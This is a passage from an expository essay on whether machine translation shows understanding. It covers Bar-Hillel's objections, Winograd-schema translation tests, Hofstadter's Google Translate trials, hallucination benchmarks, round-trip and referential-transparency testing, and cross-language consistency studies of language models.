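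Storing knowledge was only part of the problem Bar-Hillel saw. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would. He also rejected Weaver's argument that enough neighbouring words will always settle a word's meaning, because he thought this was true only for intelligent readers.

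Bar-Hillel thought that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences. But if they occur at all, a human has to check the output. He also warned against measuring progress by the number of possible translations a program rules out. A 20-word Russian sentence may start with tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. The job looks almost finished, but the program may have made only the easy choices.

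Later systems put the fourth premise in doubt. Bar-Hillel imagined that people would have to supply the machine with facts. Nobody gave large language models a list of the sizes of boxes and pens, but their training text contains a great deal about what people put into what.

The second premise also has a weakness. Readers may well use their knowledge of sizes, but a program could translate the sentence correctly without it. The story mentions a small boy and a toy, and both words probably occur near "playpen" more often than near "fountain pen". A system that translates the sentence correctly may have relied only on how often these words occur together.

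### Translation by word association

We can measure how strongly a neighbouring word favours one sense. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls such words attractors. One of its two measures is a simple count of how often a word w occurs with a sense s. The other is positive pointwise mutual information,

PPMI(w, s) = max(0, log₂ [P(w, s) / (P(w) × P(s))]),

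which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences with "pen", of which 900 are about writing and 100 about enclosures. "Toy" occurs in 20 of them, 16 about enclosures and four about writing. For the enclosure, P(w, s) is 0.016, compared with 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 expected by chance. The ratio is 8, so the PPMI is 3. For the writing instrument, P(w, s) is 0.004, less than the 0.018 expected by chance, so the PPMI is 0. "Toy" therefore biases the translation towards the enclosure, even though most pens in the collection are for writing. A sentence's bias towards a sense is the average PPMI of its words with that sense, with 0 for any word that is not an attractor.

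Bar-Hillel mentioned in passing two sentences that defeat this method, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that looks for related words would translate "pen" into French as "plume", a writing pen, in both sentences, which is right only for the first. Because the sentences contain exactly the same words, any average over the words is the same for both.

Neural networks take word order into account, so they could in principle translate both sentences correctly. They may still rely heavily on attractors, and the "attacks" in the study's title exploit this reliance. If an experimenter adds a harmless word that is a strong attractor for the wrong sense, and the translation of "pen" changes, the network was relying on association.

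### Pairs that differ in one word

Test designers made Bar-Hillel's idea systematic with Winograd schemas, which take their name from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A schema is a pair of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, lists four conditions for a valid schema. The two sentences must be identical except for a word or short phrase. Each must have a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two things, though a human reader will reliably choose one. The right choice must differ between the sentences, and simple strategies such as word association must not reveal it. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or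 small, so the adjective alone doesn't identify the noun. The pair "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic" fails the last condition, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic.

These sentences can test translation only when the target language forces a choice that English leaves open. In French, a trophy is masculine ("le trophée") and a suitcase is feminine ("la valise"), so "it" becomes "il" in the first sentence and "elle" in the second. Davis suggests doing the same with groups of people, as when Fred and George knock at the apartment where Jane and Susan live. French needs the feminine "elles" if the sentence ends "but they did not answer", and "ils" if it ends "but they did not get an answer". Of 144 published schemas, 33 can be adapted in this way. Another 11 or so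 work from French into English, because "son" and "ses" can mean either "his" or "her". When a man lifts a girl onto "ses épaules" (shoulders), the shoulders are his, but when he lifts her onto "son lit superposé" (a bunk bed), the bed is hers.

The German word "ihre" can mean "her" or "their", so translating it into English requires a choice. Suppose Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar, and the next sentence begins "Ihre Mutter war". If the sentence ends with "gestorben" (died), the mother is the kittens' and the translation should be "their mother". If it ends with "unzufrieden" (displeased), she is Marie's and it should be "her mother".

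Winograd had translation in mind from the start. In an example from the 1970 version of his thesis, city councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. He explained that a French translator would need "ils" if "they" meant the councilmen and "elles" if it meant the women. He later changed the women to demonstrators, which made the sentence clearer but meant the translator no longer had to choose between the two pronouns.

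Scoring by pair also prevents a misleading result. A system that always writes "ils" gets half of the sentences right, the same as random guessing, but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. So if a system gets 90 per cent of the pairs right, we can rule out both a fixed preference and luck.

In July 2016, Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with the masculine "ils ont dansé", although "they" could only mean the girls. Davis found no English sentence that any of them translated with a feminine plural pronoun. "She is my friend" was correctly translated as "Elle est mon amie", but "Marie is my friend" became "Marie est mon ami", with the masculine form of "friend". Since the masculine plural also covers mixed groups and is probably more common in text, always choosing it was sensible for a system that couldn't determine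 who "they" referred to.

### Larger test sets and their scores

Researchers then built test sets large enough to compare systems. Wino-X, which Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich published in 2021, has English sentences like the one about the trophy, each with two translations that differ in the pronoun. A model passes if it gives the correct translation the higher probability. Emelin and Sennrich found the set exceptionally hard for the dedicated translation models of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) used 3,774 of its sentences for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian, and tested Google Translate and Microsoft Translator as well as open models. It checked the systems' own translations for consistency, because the correct pronoun depends on the noun a system chooses. If a system translates "suitcase" with a masculine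 noun such as "bagage", the correct pronoun is "il".

WinoMT tests whether systems assign people the right gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the doctor is a woman, so Spanish needs "la doctora". Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues, who published the set in 2019, tested six systems in eight languages and found that all six were prone to errors that followed gender stereotypes about jobs. Google Translate chose the right gender in just over half of the Spanish translations. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes errors of this kind to an overreliance on statistical patterns. This is again word association, in this case between "doctor" and masculine forms.

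DiBiMT, from 2022, tests whether systems translate ambiguous words in the right sense. For each English sentence with an ambiguous noun or verb, annotators listed good and bad translations of that word in Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. For example, a Spanish translation of "a shot of whisky" should not contain "disparo", which means a gunshot. Unlike a Winograd pair, a sentence like this can be solved by association, because "whisky" is a strong clue. The set is most informative for rare senses, where the most common translation of the word is wrong.

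These scores are for older systems, mostly dedicated translation models, so we can't use them to judge the large language models of 2026. We know more about the original English challenge, in which a program only has to say what the pronoun stands for. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review by several of the researchers involved, reports that by 2019 language models with extra training on similar problems were getting more than 90 per cent right.

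According to *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), this success came without any particular advance in commonsense reasoning. The designers of a replacement called WinoGrande therefore filtered out problems that a simple program could guess from associations. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems from crowd workers, and Wino-X is a filtered subset of it.

Translating a test can remove the ambiguity it depends on. One English item is about a girl who ate fewer beans than meat because one of the two filled her up. In the machine-translated Estonian version, the verb is singular and "beans" is plural, so grammar alone reveals the answer.

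Suppose a system correctly translates hundreds of new pairs about trophies, kittens, doors and shoulders, and no simple association explains the results. Its treatment of "it" must then depend on something that connects "fit", "in" and "large" in roughly the way people's beliefs about containers do. Such a result would be good evidence for the third claim on the ladder, conceptual role, at least for the subjects the pairs cover. It would be much weaker evidence for reference, because the system might have learned these connections entirely from what people write about suitcases.

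### Hofstadter's trials of Google Translate

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), Hofstadter informally tested the service's understanding with sentences and passages in French, German and Chinese, soon after Google had switched to neural networks. The first was about a couple whose house has everything in pairs, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so the translation had "sa voiture et sa voiture", which lost the contrast. Hofstadter then wrote a French version, adding "à elle" and "à lui" to make the owners' sexes explicit. Google Translate translated this as "his own car and his own car".

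Hofstadter concluded that the program was familiar only with strings of words, not with situations such as a married life with embroidered towels. This is plausible for the first error, because a translator has to notice that the contrast is the point of the sentence. The second error supports the conclusion much less well. "À elle" means "hers" whether or not the reader knows anything about couples, and the program failed to match the French phrase to its English equivalent, which a simple rule could have done.

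The same is true of one of the German examples. "Wissenschaftlerinnen" means female scholars, and the sentence says that they were out of the question for university posts. Google Translate produced "scientists did not question anyway". A commenter on Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* pointed out that Hofstadter's text had "in frage", while standard German has "in Frage" or "infrage". In lower case, "frage" is a form of the verb "to ask", which probably explains why "question" became a verb. A human reader would correct the spelling without noticing. The program also missed the feminine ending, which is a matter of form too.

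Hofstadter also objected to "the odd" as a translation of "die Ungeraden", a term in the passage for politically undesirable people. He explained that the word nearly always means "not divisible by two", so the program had chosen the most frequent translation. Another commenter, a doctoral student in language technology, replied that this was guesswork, since a neural system can use the context and many other things might have gone wrong. Others thought "odd" was not such a bad choice. A mathematician wrote the passage and put the word in quotation marks, and he may have intended a pun on odd numbers that "undesirables" loses.

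The Chinese passage, from a memoir by Yang Jiang, was translated worst. Her husband's name, Zhongshu, contains the character for "book", and the translation at one point rendered him as "the book of fear in the book". The passage says he was supervising graduate students, but the translation called him a graduate student. Victor Mair, the Sinologist who wrote the Language Log post, ran the passage through Google Translate again and got somewhat different errors. Zhongshu's name was now correct in two places and "Zhong book" in the third, but the translation still called him a graduate student.

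Mair's main reply was that nobody should expect a machine to translate as well as a skilled and creative human. People use Google Translate to get the gist of a text, and for that it works. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog post critical of the essay, agreed that the program did not usually match even good human translators. Mair's reply defends Google Translate better than it answers Hofstadter, who had granted that the program was useful and was asking whether it understood anything.

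The standard does matter for that question, though. One phrase in the memoir looks as if it means "South study walking", and Google Translate rendered it that way. Hofstadter couldn't understand it either, until he learned from a web search that it was the title of an assistant to the emperor. Mistranslating it shows ignorance of Qing dynasty offices, which Hofstadter shared. The mistranslation "He is still a graduate student" is much better evidence for Hofstadter's view, because the Chinese sentence is ordinary and anyone who understood it would know who was supervising whom.

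Testing current systems on the same passages would show little about whether they understand them. The essay is on the web with Hofstadter's own translations next to the originals, so a language model may have learned the answers from it. Bar-Hillel's box sentence has been famous since 1960 and has the same problem. A fair test needs new sentences of the same design, perhaps about a couple with two bicycles and two toothbrushes.

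Hofstadter has partly changed his mind. In 2018, he thought that even a vastly larger database would not help, because the program lacked ideas, and that machines with ideas were extremely far away. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, partly because machine translation had improved. He also felt that GPT-4 had something more behind it than earlier programs did, which might merit the word "I".

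His next essay on translation, The Atlantic's *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, appeared a few weeks later. It mentions that bad blunders still often occur, but his main complaint is now that a message of condolence he wrote in English and had a program translate into Italian would be "slick but soulless", because it would lack the phrases he had made his own over decades. He still held that such a program has no sense of humour and no understanding of irony. A letter can lose its author's personal style and keep its truth conditions, so his main complaint has little bearing on whether the system represents what the letter says.

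### Idioms translated word for word

In his 2018 essay, Hofstadter wrote that the program "merely came out with a heap of bull", and then had it translate that remark into French. The French meant that he was simply going out with a heap of bull, with "bull" translated as the animal. Translated back into English, it became "He just went out with a pile of bulls."

Translating idioms word for word is the typical error of a system that builds the meaning of a whole from its parts. The proof that paired grammars preserve truth conditions assumes that each rule combines meanings in the same way in both languages, and idioms break this assumption. Listing the idiom as a single unit fixes this. A phrase book that pairs "kick the bucket" with the French "casser sa pipe" ("break one's pipe") translates it correctly, though nobody would say that the phrase book understands death. A system that translates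 an idiom literally has missed it, but a correct translation may show only that the idiom was in the training data.

Idioms are harder to translate when the same words can also be literal. In "The farmer kicked the bucket, and milk ran across the floor," the farmer actually kicked a bucket. Pairing this sentence with one that differs only in what happened next, such as a funeral, would test understanding better than a list of idioms, for the same reason that the trophy and suitcase example is a better test than the one about pregnant women and pills.

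New expressions are harder still. Hofstadter adapted the proverb "One swallow does not a summer make" into "One swallow does not thirst quench", which plays on two meanings of "swallow", the bird and the gulp. Google Translate chose "hirondelle", the bird, and produced a French sentence meaning that a swallow does not suck in thirst. A French translator would also find the noun hard to choose, because "hirondelle" keeps the allusion to the French proverb, which is about the same bird, while "gorgée" (a gulp) keeps the literal sense. Since nobody sucks in thirst, the verb is a clearer sign than the noun that the program missed the joke.

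### Invented content

Some translations contain things that are not in the source, which researchers call hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found them in well over 10 per cent of translations for some language pairs, mainly in translations out of English and those involving languages with little training data. Large language models have since reached rates near zero on the older test sets.

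Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, misinterprets a much higher figure from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as showing that language models hallucinate in 33 to nearly 60 per cent of translations.

Wu and colleagues, at Tianjin University and Alibaba, wanted a test that current models would fail. They took about 4.07 million English sentences, 370,000 for each of 11 target languages, and had four models translate them: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max. Three other models judged the resulting 16 million or so translations. When at least two of them reported a hallucination, the translation went to professional linguists, who confirmed and classified it. The final set has 5,435 cases, each included because at least one of the four models had already failed on it.

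Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate these sentences. GPT-4o-mini did best, with hallucinations in 33.2 per cent of them, followed closely by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Most of the others were below 60 per cent, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model from ByteDance, reached 84 per cent. These rates are useful for comparing models on difficult sentences, but they overstate how often the models hallucinate in everyday use.

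The same study found 5,435 confirmed cases among some 16 million translations, which suggests an everyday rate of roughly one in 3,000. The true rate is probably higher, since the judges may have missed some cases. Wu and colleagues also break down the rate in the large collection by text length. The highest rate is about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. All 11 target languages have plenty of training data, so neither rate is much evidence of how often such cases occur in rarer languages.

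"Invented content" is also too narrow a description of what the study counted. It has four categories:

| Category | Example from Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Added content | "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" becomes, in Chinese, a box bought on the shopping site Tmall |
| Wrong language | A heading about small arms comes out in Chinese instead of Japanese |
| No translation | A casual English message comes back as a tidier English paraphrase |
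| Repetition | One Chinese character appears over and over |

In the set, 69 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's failures and 67 per cent of Gemini's were in the wrong language. This was usually a language similar to the target, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese, or Chinese instead of Japanese, which share many characters. Only Qwen3-Max's failures were mostly added content (also 69 per cent). The number of cases per target language ranged from 51 for Chinese to 1,025 for Portuguese.

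A newer dataset, from *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), may provide better rates for more languages. Professional translators marked the exact words that were unfaithful to the source in 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs.

### What a mistranslation is evidence of

A system that mistranslates a sentence, as when "librarian" became "bookcase" in the Borges story, may have had no representation of the sentence's meaning, a wrong one, or a right one that it expressed badly. Hofstadter usually assumed the first, but different errors suggest different explanations.

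The 2016 systems translated "they" as "ils" whether men or women had danced. Any representation of the group's sex in those systems therefore had no effect on the pronoun. Translations alone cannot provide stronger evidence that a representation is missing. This evidence required a series of sentences, because a mistranslation of "The girls sang a song and they danced" on its own could have been an isolated error.

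Two explanations fit the mistranslation that turned Zhongshu from a supervisor into a graduate student. The system may have represented him as a student. Or it may have matched the words for "he", "still" and "graduate student" and joined them with the most likely English verb, without representing who was doing what. Testing the system on two Chinese sentences, one about a supervisor and one about a student, would help distinguish these explanations. If it translated both as "He is still a graduate student", the second would be more plausible.

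Many of the failures Wu and colleagues collected are of the third kind. The heading about small arms is translated correctly, with both dates intact, except that it is in Chinese and the user had asked for Japanese. The English paraphrase of the casual message also preserves what the writer said. Both count as hallucinations, but neither is evidence that the model got the content wrong.

*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives direct evidence that a model can fail to translate a text it is able to translate, because it carries out a different task. Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, sometimes answered the source text as if it were a message, elaborated on its topic or continued it. When the researchers strengthened one internal feature, the model translated the same texts correctly into Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Arabic. The examples are selected case studies, so they don't show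 how often strengthening the feature works.

The box from Tmall is harder to classify. The Chinese sentence has the right device and puts it upstairs, but adds a shop. The model's state for the sentence may have included a purchase on Tmall. Or the state may have been accurate, and the model added the name because it sounds natural in Chinese writing about new gadgets. One could ask a language model where the writer got the box. A reply that the text doesn't mention this would weakly support the second explanation, because answering a question is a separate run of the network and may involve different states from translating. The answer might also change with the language of the question. A dedicated translation model can't answer questions, so one would have to test it on more sentences or examine its internal states.

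## Measuring consistency across languages

Most tests of translation require someone who knows the right translation. Researchers can avoid this requirement by comparing a system's outputs with each other, because a mismatch between two outputs that should agree suggests that at least one is wrong. With a large language model, they can also ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers. This comparison measures cross-language consistency, the degree to which a system gives equivalent responses to inputs that are translations of each other.

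### Round trips and third languages

In round-trip translation, a system translates a text into another language and back. The tester compares the result with the original, so they don't need to know the other language. Hofstadter's "heap of bull", for example, came back from French as "a pile of bulls".

But a perfect round trip doesn't require a correct translation. Suppose someone swaps the Irish words for "dog" and "horse" in the small English–Irish program. It now translates "The farmer praises the horse" as "Molann an feirmeoir an madra", which means "The farmer praises the dog", and then translates this back as "The farmer praises the horse". If g is the outward translation and the return translation is its inverse, then g⁻¹(g(x)) = x for every sentence x, even if g changes the meaning. A system that returned the English text untranslated both times would also pass the round-trip test.

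Real systems have a similar problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, reports that early work found that a bad translation of "tit for tat" could be translated back perfectly, and that the BLEU scores of outward translations had almost no correlation with those of round trips. Translating back can also hide a mistake by recovering the original content from a faulty translation.

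A sentence can also come back from a round trip changed even though it was translated correctly. Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural, as *SemMT* (2020) notes, so "the horses" may come back from Chinese as "the horse". And because a round trip tests two translations at once, a bad result doesn't show which one was wrong.

Part of the problem was BLEU, which penalises a paraphrase for using different words. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) instead compared the vectors of the original and returned sentences. The resulting scores agreed with human judgements better than those of any earlier entry in a 2019 contest for estimating translation quality without reference translations, and the choice of system for the return translation made little difference. However, *INVAR-Agri* cites work in which such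 scores agreed well with human ratings for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences.

The system that translates back matters more when the comparison is by words. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) describes round trips of 10,000 sentences between Italian and Ladin, a small language of northern Italy. Scores fell when a different model translated back, perhaps because a model can reverse its own wording more easily. The benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) uses the same model in both directions but sends each sentence as a separate request, so the model can't see the original when translating back. Its scores measure the two directions together.

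Round trips are still useful, within limits, to people who can't read the target language. *INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 users in which seeing the text translated back made them more confident but didn't improve their translations. In another study, physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with a back-translation than with an automatic quality estimate.

A related test compares a system's direct translation with one that goes through a third language, often called a pivot. If T_AB(x) is the system's translation of x from language A into language B, the two translations are T_AC(x) and T_BC(T_AB(x)). They can differ even when every step is correct. French "Tu es prêt ?", said to a friend, should become "Bist du bereit?" in German. Through English, it first becomes "Are you ready?", which no longer shows that the speaker is talking to a friend, so a system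 could reasonably produce the formal "Sind Sie bereit?".

Research on third languages has mostly tried to improve translations rather than test them. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of methods for searching texts in other languages, says that errors can accumulate when translating through one pivot language, and that combining several pivots reduces ambiguity. A word that picks up a wrong sense when translated through French will probably not pick up the same one through German. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) describes a milder use, in which a language model receives the English sentence with a translation into a related language as a hint. For Tunisian Arabic, the hint made almost no difference. Neither paper measures how often a system's direct and indirect translations agree.

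### The same phrase in different sentences

*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) describes Purity, a tool that checks whether a noun phrase has much the same translation alone as it does inside a longer text. The idea comes from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value doesn't change what the program does. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly into Chinese when the phrase stood alone, but its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes's blood goes bad based on a movie.

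Purity finds the noun phrases in a sentence with a grammar parser and keeps those with at least three content words and at most ten words in all, since longer phrases with more content are likelier to have a single meaning. It pairs each phrase with the whole sentence and with any larger noun phrase around it, and has the system translate both members of the pair. Finding the part of the longer translation that corresponds to the phrase would be difficult, so Purity only counts words:

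distance = |words in the phrase's translation that are missing from the longer translation|

Purity counts repeated words separately, ignores word order, and treats each Chinese character as a word. It flags the pair if the distance exceeds a threshold d. Two of the researchers then checked every flagged pair by hand.

They tested Google Translate and Bing on 200 English sentences from CNN articles. The combined results were:

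| Missing characters allowed (d) | Pairs flagged | Pairs with a real error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 331 |
| 2 | 122 | 115 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 |

A stricter threshold gives more certainty that each flagged pair contains an error, but misses most of the errors. With d = 0, the flagged pairs contained 123 different faulty translations by Google and 142 by Bing. The most common fault was a mistranslated word or phrase, as when Bing rendered "the General Motors plant" as the General Motors company. In other cases the words were right but the relations between them were wrong. For example, "approval on two separate occasions" became "approve two separate occasions" in Chinese.

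Most false alarms came from phrases with more than one good translation. Chinese has two suitable words for "parts" in "other parts of the world", and Bing used a different one in each text. The parser caused a few others, for instance by treating "foreign makers thanks" as a noun phrase in a sentence about makers who had moved "thanks to lower manufacturing costs". The test also misses any error that a system makes both times, so a system that always translated "plant" as "company" would pass.

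*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) lists several related tests. One tests the reverse, that sentences with different meanings should not receive the same translation. The tester replaces a word with one that isn't a synonym, or deletes a meaningful phrase, and checks whether the translation changes.

### Asking a model the same question twice

Tests of translations alone can't show whether a system would draw the same conclusions from a sentence and its translation. Language models allow this more demanding test because they can answer questions. In *Separating form and meaning* (2023), Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes proposed having the model itself translate a question and then answer both versions. They tried this on ChatGPT in English, German and Chinese. Their larger study, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), covers English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, as well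 as English paraphrases. They call the method multisense consistency, using Frege's word "sense" loosely for any version of a question that keeps its meaning.

For a set of n questions, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to the original questions, r₁ to rₙ.
2. Have the model translate or paraphrase the questions.
3. In separate requests, collect its answers to the new versions, r₁\* to rₙ\*.
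4. Calculate the share of matching answers, C = (1/n) × Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ\*), where f is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

If someone else supplies the translation, a model might answer the two versions differently because it interprets them differently. When the model writes the translation itself, it has in effect treated the two versions as equivalent. Its translations are also new each time, so they can't have been in the training data.

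Wrong answers can still match. In one illustration, a model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The answers are consistent, although the capital is Rabat. To recognise such matches, Ohmer and colleagues compiled lists of equivalent names, such as "Berlin", "Berlijn" and "Berlino". Two answers matched if they were on the same list or, when neither was on any list, if they were identical apart from capitals, spaces and punctuation. The rule could therefore count the same wrong answer as inconsistent if its spelling differed between languages and no list included it.

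We need two more numbers to interpret C. The first is a baseline for how often answers match when the wording stays the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when the question doesn't. Ohmer and colleagues kept this randomness low but not at zero, and they measured its effect by asking the model every English question twice in exactly the same words and calculating the share of answers that matched.

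The second number is a ceiling. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 60 per cent in German. At least 20 per cent of the questions then have a right answer in English and a wrong one in German, and these can't match. Consistency therefore can't exceed

1 − |0.80 − 0.60| = 80 per cent.

C reaches this ceiling only if the model gets the same 60 per cent right in both languages and gives the same wrong answer to each of the 20 per cent it gets wrong in both. C must also be at least 0.80 + 0.60 − 1 = 40 per cent, because the model must answer at least that share of the questions correctly in both languages, and correct answers match. If a model answers everything correctly in one language, the minimum and maximum both equal its accuracy in the other, so C provides no new information. For this reason, Ohmer and colleagues left out the consistency scores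 for two of their easiest tasks, written-out sums and the atomic numbers of named elements.

### Results for GPT-3.5

The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The first questions were about simple facts, such as writers' birth years, the cities where companies have their headquarters, and Olympic medallists.

The model did worst on downhill skiing. Its answers matched 88.9 per cent of the time when it answered the same English question twice, but only 61.5 per cent of the time when it answered the original and its own English paraphrase. When the answers differed, it usually named a different skier, often one who had won another medal in the same event. For example, it correctly named Brigitte Oertli as a medallist at the 1988 Games, but answered the paraphrase with Karin Dedler. Its accuracy was under 38 per cent in every version,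 so it was often guessing. But guessing alone doesn't explain the drop, since it mostly repeated its guess when the wording stayed the same.

Ohmer and colleagues then used four standard tests of language understanding. In one, the model had to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Consistency fell to 51.2 per cent when this task was translated into German. The model's accuracy never differed by more than 12.7 points between versions of the task, so differences in accuracy alone would have allowed consistency of at least 87 per cent. Consistency was higher, above 84 per cent in every version, on a task that involved choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, for instance whether someone had packed an item in bubble wrap because it was fragile or because it was small. The scores on these two tasks are not directly comparable, because the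 tasks differ in difficulty and the first has three possible answers while the second has two.

The 2023 study had found similar inconsistencies. For instance, when asked whether two sentences mean the same thing, an earlier version of the model gave the same answer to the English original and its own German translation 84 per cent of the time. For Chinese, the figure was 76 per cent.

### Were the translations to blame?

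If a model translates a question badly, it may give a different answer only because it is answering a different question. Ohmer and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. Native speakers read the translated instructions and question templates and judged them largely correct, though sometimes too close to the English. For the sums, an automatic check showed that the model had translated both numbers correctly in more than 99 per cent of German and Dutch items, but in only 89.2 per cent of Italian and 81.0 per cent of Swedish ones. Even in Swedish, there were far fewer mistranslations than inconsistent answers.

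For the standard tests, the researchers scored the model's translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings of translations. If bad translations were the main cause of inconsistency, the items with the best translations should have had the most consistent answers. The correlation between translation score and consistency was close to zero for most tasks and highest, at 0.21, for reading comprehension in Swedish. Keeping only the items with high translation scores changed consistency by less than three points.

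They also replaced the model's translations of the test sentences with professional ones. Consistency fell in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and rose by 0.7 points in the seventh. The model was therefore usually slightly more consistent with its own translations, even though they were imperfect.

Some of the inconsistency came from the instructions rather than the content of the sentences. In another experiment, Ohmer and colleagues translated only the instructions or only the test sentences. For the German inference task, consistency was 57.9 per cent when only the instructions were in German, but 88.5 per cent when only the sentences were. Most of the inconsistency behind the low score of 51.2 per cent thus came from how the model interpreted a long and complicated instruction. Reading comprehension showed the reverse pattern, with consistency of 94.1 per cent for German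 instructions and 84.7 per cent for German passages and questions.

The last analysis used the questions about writers and companies, which the researchers had divided evenly among countries where people speak the five languages. The model tended to answer more accurately when the language of the question matched the country. For instance, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across all the languages. Italian questions about writers were the only exception.

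### Swiss referendums

Recent models range from almost perfectly consistent to very inconsistent. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler tested nine language models on 48 Swiss federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. The Swiss government publishes an official booklet for each vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the translations were the government's. Each model was given a short summary of each proposal and had to answer yes or no. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the comparison because it refused to answer 98 per cent of the German questions.

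| Model | Yes: German (%) | Yes: French (%) | Yes: Italian (%) | Yes: Romansh (%) | Same answer in all languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81.2 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77.1 |
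| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50.0 |

There are only 48 votes, so each counts for about two percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave different answers on one vote and Claude on three, which is too small a difference to rank them. Mistral gave different answers on 24, and the gap between it and either of the others is far too large to be chance.

Barmettler dropped refused answers and compared the rest, so a vote on which a model answered in three languages and refused in the fourth could count as fully consistent. Dropping refusals can only raise a model's score, and it probably helped Mistral most, which refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. Mistral's 82 per cent of yes votes in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers. If the refusals had counted as no, the figure would have been about 48 per cent.

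Grok's score is also less impressive than it looks, because it rarely answered yes, and a model that always answers no is perfectly consistent. If its answers in the four languages had been independent, with the same proportions of yes and no, they would still have agreed on about 61 per cent of the votes (0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87, plus a tiny chance of four yeses). The same calculation gives about 13 per cent for GPT-5.4, so its score of 97.9 per cent is much more impressive.

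GPT-5.4 also voted with the Swiss majority in 97.9 per cent of cases, a separate measure with the same value. Barmettler warns that models may have memorized the results from news reports in their training data. Memorized results could also lead a model to give the same answer in every language, which may partly explain the high consistency. Barmettler found no significant difference in how often models sided with the majority on votes held before and after the models' release dates, but Command A and Llama had only eight later votes each.

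### Consistency about facts

Other benchmarks from 2026 test models on facts, so consistency can be compared with correctness. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata, a database of facts, and made false ones by replacing the subject or object. Five models judged the statements in eight languages. Four were small enough to run on local hardware. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had also written the sentences, which may have given it an advantage.

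Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, recognised true statements slightly better in Korean (88 per cent) than in German (85 per cent). But when statements were made false by replacing the subject with a plausible substitute, it rejected 56 per cent of them in German and only 29 per cent in Korean. When the object was replaced instead, the gap was 28 points. So in Korean the model classified most statements as true, true and false alike. A test with only true statements would not have shown this. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean. Park and colleagues say Mistral Nemo does, but it also did much worse in Korean and Japanese.

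The two Qwen3 models seemed more consistent when rejecting false statements, but the larger one accepted only 22 per cent of the true statements in Korean and 25 per cent in Japanese. Much of its consistency came from favouring one answer, as Grok's did in the referendums.

One way to avoid rewarding shared mistakes is to count only the questions that a model gets right in English. The measure in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) is

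1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English).

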